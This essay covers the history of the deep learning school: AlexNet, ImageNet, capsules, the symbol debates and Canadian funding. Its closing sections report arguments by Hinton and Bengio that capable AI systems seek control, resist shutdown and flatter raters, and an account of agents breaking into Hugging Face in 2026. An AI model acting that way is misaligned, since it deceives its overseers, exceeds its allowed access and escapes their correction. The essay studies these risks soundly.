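The same year, the group entered a contest to recognise German traffic signs, organised by researchers in Bochum. The data were more than 50,000 photographs of 43 kinds of sign, many of them blurred, faded or partly hidden. The Lugano committee of convolutional networks classified 99.46% of the test images correctly. People who took the same test averaged 98.84%, and a convolutional network from Pierre Sermanet and LeCun scored 98.31%. The best method without a neural network, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), scored 96.14%. The committee made fewer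 than half as many errors as the people and about a seventh as many as the random forest.

Most computer vision researchers carried on as before. They could reasonably point out that traffic signs are flat and designed to be easy to recognise, and that the organisers had already cut each sign out of its surroundings. Recognising animals and furniture in ordinary photographs looked much harder.

### ImageNet

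Fei-Fei Li began building a collection of such photographs, called ImageNet, at Princeton in 2007 and continued at Stanford. Her team took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, and searched the web for pictures of each one. The team then paid tens of thousands of people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check that each picture matched its category. By 2012 ImageNet had about 15 million labelled images in some 22,000 categories.

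The annual contest, which started in 2010, used 1,000 of these categories, including more than 100 breeds of dog, and about 1.2 million training images. Each program could name five categories for a test image, because a photograph often shows several objects but has only one label. Its answer counted as an error if the correct category was not among the five. The winning program's error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. The leading programs first described each image with features that people had designed, such as the directions of edges in small patches, and then trained a classifier on those descriptions.

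Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network in the 2012 ImageNet competition. The network took colour images of 224 by 224 pixels as input and had eight layers of adjustable weights.

| Layer | What it contains | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, applied at every fourth position | 35,000 |
| 2 | 256 filters of 5 by 5 | 307,000 |
| 3 | 384 filters of 3 by 3 | 885,000 |
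| 4 | 384 filters of 3 by 3 | 664,000 |
| 5 | 256 filters of 3 by 3 | 442,000 |
| 6 | 4,096 units, each connected to all of layer 5's pooled output | 37.7 million |
| 7 | 4,096 units, each connected to all of layer 6 | 16.8 million |
| 8 | 1,000 output units, one for each category | 4.1 million |

After the first, second and fifth layers, pooling keeps the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. The final layer converts its 1,000 sums into probabilities that add up to 1. After training, most of the first layer's filters responded to edges at various angles or to patches of colour. The five layers of filters hold only about 4% of the 61 million weights, but removing any one of these layers raised the error rate of the network's first guess by about two percentage points.

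The design combined nearly every improvement of the previous few years. The hidden units were rectified linear units, which in a smaller test had reached the same training error six times faster than S-shaped ones. The network used dropout in its sixth and seventh layers and overfitted badly without it. The program also enlarged the training set by cutting slightly different squares out of each image, flipping them and shifting their colours. Krizhevsky split the network across two gaming cards, because one did not have enough memory, and wrote the code that let them exchange results at certain layers. Training took five or six days on the two cards, while Google's network of the same year had used 1,000 machines.

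The network started from random weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that they had left out unsupervised pretraining to keep things simple, though they expected it to help. Their most famous success therefore did not use the technique that had restarted interest in deep networks in 2006.

Their winning entry had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival, from the University of Tokyo. The entry averaged seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the whole of ImageNet, with its millions of additional labelled images. An average of five networks trained only on the contest's data had an error rate of 16.4%, and a single network 18.2%. The fairest comparison is therefore 16.4% with 26.2%, a gap of nearly ten points in a contest where the previous year's improvement had been about two.

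The researchers presented the result at a computer vision conference in Florence in October 2012. More than five years later, an audience member told Cardon and colleagues that Hinton had locked Krizhevsky in a room until the program worked, and that Krizhevsky knew nothing about computer vision and won with an error rate of 17% against 27%. The figures are slightly off. The 17% may come from the published paper, which gives that error rate for the network on the 2010 contest data. The description of Krizhevsky is less reliable, because he had spent years on image recognition and had helped put together CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small labelled photographs named after the institute that helped pay for it.

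The same witness recalled that leading figures in the room objected that the method could not handle various difficulties, and that LeCun stood up at the back to answer for Krizhevsky. Li asked LeCun whether these networks were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and he said they were "exactly the same". The filters, shared weights and backpropagation were the same, but he left out the rectified units, dropout, graphics cards and Li's own 1.2 million labelled images, without which the networks of the 1980s could not have won. In the following year's contest, most of the leading entries were convolutional networks.

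## Which of the school's claims proved right, 2012–2026

Hinton's opponents in computer vision conceded soon after the ImageNet result. He told Tom Mitchell, in *Machine Learning*, a podcast series about the field's history, that two of the most vigorous, Jitendra Malik and Andrew Zisserman, looked at the numbers and said he had been right. About a year later Zisserman's group was building better networks than Hinton's. Machine translation came next. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio in Montreal added a mechanism called attention to a translation network, which let it weigh every word of the original sentence when choosing each word of the translation. Google researchers built the transformer around attention in 2017, and almost every large language model is a transformer.

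The school made several claims. Its members differed in how strongly they believed each one, and some claims held up better than others.

| Claim | What had happened by 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with many layers, trained on large data sets, beat features that people design | They had replaced hand-designed features in vision, speech, translation and language | Right |
| Deep networks need unsupervised pretraining with Boltzmann machines | Vision and speech systems had dropped it within a few years | Wrong |
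| Networks should learn mainly from unlabelled data | Language models do, by predicting text | Right, by a different method |
| Learning should imitate the brain | Backpropagation, which has no known counterpart in the brain, still trained nearly every network | Mostly wrong |
| Capsules should replace ordinary units | They had not worked well beyond small images | Wrong so far |
| Reasoning does not need hand-written symbols | Networks reasoned without them, but many of the strongest systems also used programs, search or proof checkers | Mostly right, still disputed |

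### Learned features

The first claim made the group famous, and it has held up better than its supporters expected. Hinton admitted to Mitchell that even after the speech and image results, his group didn't really realise that the same approach would work for language, although the family-tree network of 1986 had been a tiny language model.

Later networks needed less built-in knowledge than LeCun's. In 2020 a Google team cut images into square patches and fed them to a transformer, which has no filters sliding across the image. It did worse than a good convolutional network when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but better after pretraining on 300 million. The knowledge about neighbouring pixels that LeCun had put in by hand was useful when data were scarce, but a network could learn it with enough data.

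Deep networks took longest to outperform other methods on tables of mixed data, such as a bank's customer records. A 2022 comparison by Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux found that methods based on decision trees still beat deep networks on tables of about 10,000 rows. In 2025 a transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables outperformed the tree-based methods on small data sets.

### Pretraining

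Hinton is the researcher best known for backpropagation, but he had put his hopes in Boltzmann machines long before 2006. He told Mitchell that he had been a co-author of the two-volume 1986 work that made connectionism popular, but withdrew at the last minute because he had decided that Boltzmann machines were the future and backpropagation was "a silly idea". He now calls this a mistake.

The 2006 method revived Boltzmann machines, but by 2012 better units, better starting weights, more labelled data and faster chips had made the method mostly unnecessary.

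Pretraining returned in 2018 with language models. Hinton's former student Sutskever co-wrote the paper on OpenAI's first GPT, which learned to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. OpenAI then trained it a little further on each of 12 language tasks, and it beat the best earlier results on nine. As in 2006, the network learned from unlabelled data first and labelled data second, but almost everything else was different. GPT had no Boltzmann machines, and ordinary backpropagation trained all its layers together in both stages.

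Hinton's 2006 argument that labels carry too little information to set a network's many weights also applied to language models. They learn by predicting the next word, so the text supplies the labels and nobody has to write them. Picking one word out of 50,000 takes up to 15.6 bits, compared with 3.3 for a digit, and a large model now trains on trillions of words. LeCun made a similar argument in 2016, when he compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake and learning from labels as only the icing. He was thinking mostly of video, but the approach succeeded in text.

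The 2024 Nobel Prize in physics complicates this record. Hinton and John Hopfield shared it "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" (quoted in Sandusky), and the Nobel committee's account of Hinton's share centred on the Boltzmann machine. Four months earlier, Hinton had described it to Galanos (2024), who was recording a history of AI at Edinburgh, as "a great idea that never worked that well". The Boltzmann machine helped revive the field, and its basis in statistical physics suits a physics prize, but the award is not evidence that the method succeeded.

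### The brain as a model

Hinton went into the field to find out how the brain works, and the 2004 CIFAR programme promised machines that learn in ways similar to people. Hinton's 1992 prediction that artificial learning would converge on evolution's methods has not come true so far.

Some good ideas did come from studying the brain. Fukushima based the layout of his neocognitron on studies of the cat's visual cortex, and LeCun's networks descend from it. But nobody has shown that neurons send error signals backwards through the connections that carried the original signal, as backpropagation requires. Language models also learn from far more language than people do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion word fragments, more than 100,000 times as many.

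Hinton kept trying to reconcile backpropagation with how the brain learns. In 2020 he revived the idea that the brain uses something like backpropagation, with differences in neural activity carrying the error signal. In 2022 he proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on artificial "negative" examples. He reported that it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did not generalise quite as well on several small problems. Few people have used the algorithm in large systems.

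### Capsules

Capsule networks were Hinton's most public bet after 2012. An ordinary unit outputs one number, while a capsule outputs a list of numbers, called a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that some part, such as a nose, is present, and its direction represents the nose's position, size and tilt.

Each capsule multiplies its vector by a learned matrix to predict the vector of every capsule in the layer above, so a tilted nose predicts a face with the same tilt. If the nose and the mouth predict the same face, the network sends more of their output to the face capsule. It repeats this adjustment a few times for each image, in a procedure called routing by agreement. The aim was to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles without needing thousands of examples.

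Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton published a working version of capsules in 2017, which misread only 0.25% of MNIST digits. "History is going to repeat itself," Hinton told the New York Times, adding "I think", according to the University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* (2017). In an interview with Hinton published by Synced (2021), the interviewer said capsules had "sort of faded from view" before he brought out a new version.

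Capsule networks had trouble with anything much larger than images of digits. *Vanishing Activations* (2023) tested four routing methods and found the same difficulty with all of them. Part of the difficulty was that activations were often very small, which may limit how much information passes between layers. This can happen because the formula that keeps a capsule's length below 1 turns a length s into s²/(1 + s²). A length of 1 becomes 0.5, and if the matrices leave lengths unchanged, the next three layers reduce it to 0.2, 0.04 and 0.0015.

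Hardware may also have held capsules back, because routing is poorly suited to graphics cards and similar chips, which are fastest at large matrix multiplications. But *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) found that the trained capsule networks it examined did not build a tree of parts and wholes for each image, as they are supposed to. This is a more basic fault, and faster chips would not have fixed it. Hinton's forecast was wrong, even though he made it about his own subject and at the height of his reputation.

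### Can networks reason without symbols?

The oldest objection to neural networks in Hinton's career was that they couldn't do recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. He told Galanos that he heard this from other students in Edinburgh, who considered recursion the essence of intelligence. In 1973 he built a recursive network that drew a capital I by first drawing a T and then adding a stroke at the bottom, using temporary changes to its weights to remember where it had broken off. Nobody knew how to train hidden units, so he had to specify what every group of neurons should do at every step, and the network showed only that recursion was possible, not that it could be learned.

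Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist, has made a related objection since the 1990s. In his example, a network learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111 after the same examples, a person answers 1111, but a simple network tends to output 1110. The last input was always 0 during training, so backpropagation never changed the weights on that input from their random starting values. Marcus concluded that such networks fit the region their examples cover, and that a mind also needs operations on variables, such as "copy x whatever x is".

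Marcus was right about those networks. Transformers partly avoid the problem because they apply the same weights at every position, so copying learned in one place works in others. Human designers chose to share the weights, much as LeCun chose to share filters, but nobody writes the rules. Hinton told Mitchell that Marcus published a chapter around 2015 saying networks would never handle language because it involves novel sentences, when translation networks were "already doing it". This is an opponent's paraphrase, and Marcus has usually argued for combining networks with symbols rather than for abandoning networks.

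The dispute resumed in 2025, when researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles including the Tower of Hanoi. Solving it with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023. The models did well with a few discs and failed almost completely with about ten. Critics replied that the test partly measured whether a model would write out a long list of moves and had enough room to do so, and that the same models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs. Marcus pointed out that symbolic programs had solved it in the 1950s. Both the critics and Marcus have a point. A model that writes a correct program has expressed the general rule, even if it makes mistakes when it has to carry out a thousand steps itself.

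Many strong systems combine neural networks with symbolic methods. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used networks to suggest and evaluate moves and a search procedure to look ahead. In 2024 two DeepMind systems together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of them, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. Language models now routinely run code and search the web.

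Marcus cites these hybrids as evidence for his view. Hinton has mocked the idea of keeping symbolic systems and adding networks to them, comparing it to using an electric motor to inject petrol into an engine. In 2025 experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad while writing in ordinary language, so formal proof was not necessary at that level. Formal proof is still valuable because Lean can certify an argument that no person has checked. Symbolic AI contributed the search methods and the logic on which Lean depends, but its central claim that people would have to write down the knowledge proved wrong.

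### LeCun's objection to language models

LeCun's doubts are harder for the group to dismiss because he shares its record. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company, and in 2026 he still says large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks machines need "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions.

One of his arguments is that errors compound as a model writes. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each word and can't correct a wrong word, the chance that n words are all acceptable is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, a 100-word answer has a 37% chance of being acceptable throughout, and a 1,000-word answer has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. The formula assumes that errors are permanent, but models trained to reason at length often notice a mistake and go back to fix it.

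Another argument is about data. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerves (16,000 waking hours at about 2 million bytes a second) and has learned from them how objects behave. That is roughly as much data as all the text a large language model is trained on. Others reply that text already contains much of what people have learned by looking. LeCun underestimated this in 2022, when he said that no model trained on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. He could still be right about robots, which remain far behind chatbots, but either way at least one member of the group is badly wrong about the technology they developed.

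### Off by a factor of a million

In 2019 Hinton said that the group had underestimated the data and computing power it needed by a factor of about a million, and that it could not have known. He told Mitchell that after 1986 "we thought we'd solved everything", and that they had, except that they didn't realise the main problem was needing more of both.

A factor of a million is about 20 doublings. If the computing that a given sum buys doubles every 18 months to two years, that takes 30 to 40 years. An experiment in the 1980s would hardly have revealed the destination. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing used in training. Ten times more computing multiplies the loss by 0.89. Bengio's 2003 model had a perplexity of 109 on news text, and the formula would bring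 that down to about 65. A million times more multiplies the loss by 0.5 and brings the perplexity down to about 10. (Kaplan's group measured much later models on other text, so this only gives a sense of the scale.)

Some evidence was available earlier. In 1993 Corinna Cortes, Jackel, Vapnik and others at Bell Labs showed how to estimate a classifier's error on a large data set by training it on small ones and extending the curve. A similar study of larger networks could have shown that their errors were still falling, but not that a network would one day write programs.

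Hinton complained to Galanos that people believed for many years that networks got trapped in local optima, "never actually doing empirical tests". The test is to stop where training stalls and check whether the error rises in every direction, as it would at a local minimum. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, a point with 100 directions would be a local minimum about once in 10³⁰ cases. Real networks are less random than that. Hinton's own side took nearly 30 years to run the test, but in 2014 Bengio's group found evidence that points with high error were usually saddles, where the error still falls in some directions. Hinton blames symbolic AI for the myth, although many of the reviewers who raised the objection in the 1990s believed in learning.

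Hinton told Galanos that Lighthill, another old critic, and McCarthy had both reasonably assumed in the 1970s that computers would not become a million times faster. On that assumption, Hinton said, Lighthill was completely right that symbolic AI could not work. The same assumption would have ruled out Hinton's own approach. As a student, Hinton kept asking his supervisor for six more months, and he said it was lucky he hadn't told the supervisor it would take 50 years.

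The group's best reason for its belief was that the brain is a network that learns. This was a good argument that some network could learn, but a weak one that backpropagation in particular would work or that success would come within their lifetimes. They were right about the main question, but their evidence should have left a careful person uncertain.

### Lesson or lottery?

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) offers one way someone could have known that the school would prove right. Rich Sutton, a specialist in learning by trial and error at the University of Alberta, argues that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a general method that exploits growing computing power overtakes it. His examples are chess, where search beat Kasparov in 1997, and later Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He writes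 that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving with more computing power.

If Sutton is right, the group showed sound judgement in betting on learning, but its persistence mattered less, because neural networks were more or less bound to take over the field once computing became cheap. Sutton also says that building in "how we think we think" does not work in the long run. That counts against the group's other bets, such as capsules, which built in a theory of how people perceive parts and wholes.

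The rule is less helpful as a forecast. Support vector machines were also a general learning method with little built-in knowledge, so the rule would not have excluded them in 1995. To exclude them, someone would have had to notice that the computation they needed grew with the square of the number of examples, and to expect millions of labelled images. Brooks (2019) adds in *A Better Lesson* that people designed the convolutional networks that Sutton counts as a success for computing, and built in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the image. The transformer results on images only partly answer this objection, because people designed the transformer too.

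*The Hardware Lottery*, a 2020 essay by Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gives luck a larger role. Hooker says an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She argues that neural networks lost for decades because ordinary processors were poor at the many simultaneous multiplications they require. In her view, they then won by a fluke, because people who played video games had paid for chips that did these multiplications well.

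Graphics cards ran large networks roughly 30 to 70 times faster than ordinary processors. This fluke was worth about a decade of progress at the usual pace, since the gain equals five or six doublings in speed. A rich company could have bought the same computing power sooner, as Google did with its 1,000 machines, but a student in Toronto could not have afforded it.

Hinton recognised the value of graphics chips early, though he did not foresee them. A former student, Richard Szeliski, told him about them in about 2006. In 2009 Hinton advised an audience of a thousand at NIPS to buy Nvidia cards. He then asked Nvidia for a free one, and the company refused.

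Hooker's argument also suggests that some neglected method might have done as well on hardware built for it. Nobody can rule this out, and it becomes harder to test as chips grow more specialised. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage step by step instead of writing it word by word. Still, neural networks had beaten strong rivals in speech, vision, translation and games by the late 2010s, often by large margins, so luck with hardware explains the timing of their success better than the success itself.

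### Schmidhuber's complaint

Schmidhuber has argued for more than a decade that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun received credit for other people's work. He objected to their 2015 review of deep learning in Nature, to the Turing Award and to Hinton's Nobel Prize. The earlier work he cites includes the multilayer networks that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained in Ukraine in the 1960s, Linnainmaa's version of backpropagation, and Amari's 1972 work on the kind of memory network later named after Hopfield. He also cites his own group's results, including a form of unsupervised pretraining from 1991, the LSTM, and Cireşan's contest victories before ImageNet.

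Hinton answered in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and that a public argument with Schmidhuber would only encourage him. He repeated to Mitchell that several groups had invented it and that his own group had shown it could learn useful representations. He also joked that he had used temporary "fast weights" in 1973 and that Schmidhuber had invented them in the 1990s. The joke has a point, but Hinton never published that work, and publication lets others build on an idea.

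Schmidhuber is largely right about the dates, but the prizes reward more than being first. The Turing citation, which Farrow reproduces, credits the three with conceptual foundations, experiments and engineering advances, and does not call them the inventors of neural networks. Hinton thinks the credit is uneven. He told Galanos that David Willshaw, the one colleague in Edinburgh who believed in neural networks, built a memory network about ten years before Hopfield's and never got the recognition he deserved.

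Whether the group had its ideas first matters little in judging its judgement, because people can be right about an idea they didn't invent. It does matter that others were right too. If having been right about neural networks lends authority, then Schmidhuber, Amari and many less famous researchers also have it.

### Would it have happened without Canada?

The breakthrough in image recognition would probably have come without the Toronto group, and not much later. By 2011 Cireşan's networks in Lugano were winning image contests on graphics cards. In New York, LeCun saw that convolutional networks could win the ImageNet contest, but all the students and postdoctoral researchers he tried to interest declined. In Toronto, Sutskever insisted on entering, and Hinton "didn't really want to work on it". If one of LeCun's students had agreed, the breakthrough might have come from New York. The data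 set, the chips and the convolutional design all came from outside Canada.

The speech results depended more on Toronto, because its students took the method into the companies. The attention mechanism came from Montreal, and Toronto trained Sutskever, who helped build GPT and the translation networks that preceded it. Without the Canadian laboratories, the change in computer vision would perhaps have come a year or two later, and the field's senior figures would now be different people. The effect on language is harder to guess.

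### From minority to establishment

At the end of 2012 Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company solely to sell it, and auctioned it from a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe. Microsoft, Google, DeepMind and the Chinese company Baidu bid. The three founders stopped the bidding at $44 million because they preferred to work at Google. LeCun joined Facebook a year later. In March 2019 Hinton, LeCun and Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award and shared its $1 million prize.

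Governments followed the companies. According to Sandusky, Hinton was among those who advised CIFAR and the federal government on a national AI strategy in 2016. Ottawa announced the strategy in 2017 and gave CIFAR C$125 million to administer. Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, received C$44 million. The rest went to the Vector Institute in Toronto, which Hinton co-founded and serves as chief scientific adviser, and to Amii in Edmonton, where Sutton is based.

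In *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec*, the Montreal scholars Colleret and Gingras (2020) examined who controlled AI funding in the province and counted at least C$960.3 million in public money announced since 2016. In 2019 Quebec's government gave four AI organisations just over C$80 million, about C$20 million more than the entire budget of the province's fund for research in natural sciences and engineering.

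They also listed the members of the main boards and advisory councils and linked any two people who sat on the same one. In this network of 88 people, Bengio had direct links to 77. The next most connected, the businesswoman Hélène Desmarais and the McGill administrator Martha Crago, had 43 each. Organisations that Bengio helped to lead were due to control more than C$550 million.

Many of the same people advised on the spending and benefited from it. The council that advised Quebec recommended C$80 million over five years for Mila, and six of the council's members or observers held positions there. Colleret and Gingras found that the main recommendations helped the organisations of everyone on the council except two deputy ministers. Nine of the 20 Mila researchers who received federally funded chairs in 2018 and 2019 also had ties to companies such as Google, Facebook and Samsung.

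The network shows who held seats, not how much power they had, and Bengio was only an observer on the Quebec council. Also, when a government wants advice on a specialised subject, most of the experts stand to gain. Colleret and Gingras wrote before ChatGPT and dismissed the promises made for AI as hyperbole, which looks too sweeping now. Their criticism of how Quebec spent the money does not depend on that judgment, and it got stronger in late 2020, when the American company ServiceNow bought Element AI, which Bengio had co-founded, for a reported US$230 million. Ottawa, Quebec and the province's pension fund manager had put about C$137 million into Element AI.

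Colleret and Gingras call this "betting everything on one horse", meaning deep learning. Hinton's career benefited from the opposite policy. He told Galanos that Newell thought neural networks were nonsense but wanted Carnegie Mellon to have one person working on them, in case they eventually worked. In the same interview Hinton complained that researchers in the older tradition now ask for a share of government money for AI, and said, "That's not what the money was for."

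## Why Hinton and Bengio came to fear catastrophe

Hinton and Bengio began warning the public of an AI catastrophe in the spring of 2023, after neural networks had taken over the field and a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and on 1 May Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Their earlier statements show what each had changed his mind about.

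### Hinton in 2015, Bengio in 2016

In 2015 Hinton already doubted that people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. That year he gave a talk at the Royal Society in London, where he met Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had argued that such a machine might escape human control. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) records their conversation. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and said he was "in the camp that is hopeless". When Bostrom asked what he meant, he replied that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

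When the magazine's reporter asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said that a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but that less intelligent things generally have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

In 2023 Hinton mainly changed his mind about how soon the problem of controlling AI would arrive. His warnings are more consistent with his past views than the story of a sudden conversion suggests. That consistency is not entirely to his credit, since he already doubted that control was possible but continued his work because the problem seemed to belong to a later generation.

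Bengio had a technical reason for thinking the danger was remote. In 2015 he signed an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial, but in January 2016 he told MIT Technology Review that some people were greatly overestimating the field's progress. Machines learned slowly, from millions of examples, and improved only at narrow tasks, so he thought they had little in common with a machine that rapidly makes itself more intelligent. He was right about the networks of 2016 but wrong to expect their limits to last, a mistake that many of the people who dismissed his own work had also made.

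### Mortal computers

During his last years at Google, Hinton tried to build neural networks that worked more like brains. Ordinary computers store each weight as a number, but Hinton wanted chips in which each weight was a physical property, how easily a component conducts electricity. Rothman's New Yorker profile, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023), reports Hinton's estimate that such a machine might run on 30 watts instead of a megawatt.

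The drawback was that nobody could copy the weights from one chip to another, so when a chip broke, everything it had learned would be lost. Hinton called this mortal computing, and said that each new machine would "have to go to school". Working on it made him think about what ordinary digital networks can do that neither brains nor mortal computers can.

### Ten thousand copies of one network

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a network on 10,000 computers. It can train them together in four steps:

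1. All the copies start with the same weights.
2. Each copy processes different text, and backpropagation calculates a correction for every weight.
3. The computers average the 10,000 corrections for each weight.
4. Every copy applies the average, so the copies are identical again and each has learned from all the text.

People can't do this, because no two brains have the same connections. A teacher can only produce sentences, and the student has to change her own connections until she would say similar things.

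By Hinton's figures, people in conversation pass on a few bytes of information a second, while digital networks can share gigabytes, about a billion times as much. He estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has about a trillion weights. If the correction to each weight takes two bytes, each copy shares two trillion bytes in every round of averaging. A person who talked for 16 hours a day at three bytes a second would need about 32,000 years to pass on that much.

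These figures exaggerate the advantage. Many of the bytes are redundant, and in 2017 Yujun Lin and colleagues compressed the corrections by a factor of up to 600 without making the trained network less accurate. A short sentence can also achieve a lot because the listener already knows so much. "The bridge is closed" is enough to make a driver plan a new route. And the copies that answer the public's questions normally have fixed weights, so they don't learn from one another while in use. Even so, a billion divided by 600 is more than a million, and pooling during training helps explain how one model can store more facts than any person knows.

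Digital weights also outlast the machines that hold them, because if one computer fails, the same weights can be loaded onto another. Hinton told Rothman that because digital networks are immortal and easy to copy, "we should be concerned about digital intelligence taking over from biological intelligence".

### Is backpropagation better than the brain?

Hinton also began to suspect that backpropagation is a better learning method than whatever the brain uses. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. He estimates that GPT-4 has a hundredth as many but stores thousands of times more facts than any one person knows. If both estimates are right, GPT-4 stores at least 100,000 times more facts per connection than the brain does.

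Hinton had spent years looking for a learning method that a brain could use, and the forward-forward algorithm was one result. His methods worked on small networks, but backpropagation did better as the networks grew. Until early 2023 he believed that making artificial networks more like biological ones would improve them, and this belief had guided much of his research. Then it occurred to him that digital networks might be better than biological ones. He took no pleasure in this, and told Rothman that backpropagation was "so unsatisfying intellectually".

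This is weak evidence about the brain. One researcher's failure to find the brain's method doesn't show that the method is inferior. OpenAI has not confirmed the size of GPT-4, and much of the brain's wiring handles vision and movement rather than storing facts. Language models also need far more words than a child hears, so the brain may well be better at learning from limited experience. But companies can give a network more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it can overtake people at many tasks without learning as efficiently.

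Using ChatGPT made Hinton more uneasy. He once wrote a one-line reply to Fox News, "Fox News is an oxy moron", and asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It said the line implied that Fox was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it said the line also implied that Fox was addictive, like the drug OxyContin, which astonished him. One joke is weak evidence, but Hinton also had a general argument. He said a system has to understand what words mean to predict the next one really well, so training it to predict forces it to understand.

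In May 2023 Hinton told the New York Times that he used to think AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. That month he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

### Why a machine would want control

Hinton's case that a more intelligent machine would be dangerous rests on a separate argument about goals. He told Rothman that a system can be effective only if it can create its own subgoals. A system asked to organise a conference, for example, must work out for itself that it needs a hall. The subgoal "get more control" helps with almost any goal, and he said nobody knows how to prevent systems from ever wanting it. The control need not be physical, because a persuasive system could get people to act for it.

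Bostrom had made this argument years earlier. In his version, which the New Yorker described in 2015, even a system that only aimed to win a game might gather resources and try to stop people from switching it off. The reasoning applies to any sufficiently capable planner, whether or not it is a neural network. LeCun rejects the argument, and told Rothman that the desire to dominate comes from testosterone, not intelligence.

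How much control an agent has reason to seek depends on its goal. An agent with an hour to book a flight benefits from having the traveller's card number, but not from taking over the airline. Money, computers, influence over regulators and protection against being switched off would all help an agent that must maximise a company's profits for ten years. Hinton's argument is therefore much stronger for systems that pursue broad goals over long periods than for the chatbots of 2023. Companies have since been building systems that pursue such goals, because customers will pay for agents that can work alone for longer.

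Hinton still argues that AI may derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even if nobody intends any harm. He says so in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), a Fortune article published ten days after he briefed US senators. In August 2025, he turned the exception he had mentioned in 2015 into a proposal that developers give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her baby. He has not explained how to train such an instinct.

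### Bengio's change of mind

The speed of progress was also Bengio's first reason for concern. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, published in April 2025, Bengio (2025) says ChatGPT made him realise that AI was advancing much faster than he and his colleagues had anticipated. The technology he was now playing with would have sounded like science fiction a few years earlier. He told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades.

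Bengio had known the main arguments about loss of control for some years before 2023, and he has also tried to explain why he took so long to take them seriously. In an August 2023 essay on the psychology of AI researchers facing these risks, he described how hard it is for people to accept that work they are proud of might do great harm. His explanation also applies to colleagues who still disagree with him, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since people may have good reasons for rejecting a conclusion that would hurt them.

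His early warnings covered accidents and deliberate misuse, such as someone giving a machine the goal of preserving itself. In an article that Marxistarkiv republished in Swedish, he also argued that AI systems at a truly human level could improve themselves and become, in effect, a new and more intelligent species. People have driven hundreds of other species to extinction, mostly without meaning to, and he fears that humanity could be next.

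### How training can produce unwanted goals

Bengio set out the mechanism most fully in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, an essay published on 11 September 2026 about that summer's incidents. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio says he uses words like "seek" and "try" as shorthand. After trial-and-error training, a system acts as though it wants what earned it rewards, but his argument doesn't depend on its having feelings or intentions like a person's.

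He traces the behaviour to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to imitate human writing. People with goals wrote that text, and it often deals with self-preservation and control, so the model picks up some of those patterns. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, training makes rewarded behaviour more likely and penalised behaviour less likely. Companies use it to teach models to reason through problems, use software tools to carry out tasks, and behave in ways that human raters approve of. Raters can reward only what they notice and like, so a model that flatters them may score higher than one that tells them the truth.

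Bengio argues that once training has produced a system that searches for actions likely to achieve its goals, people can predict its behaviour by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. Such a system would try to stay in operation, learn about its surroundings and gain control over them, because these help with almost any goal. Agents with overlapping goals would also benefit from communicating with each other. He expects larger models with longer training to search better, so he expects worse incidents unless developers change how they train the most advanced models.

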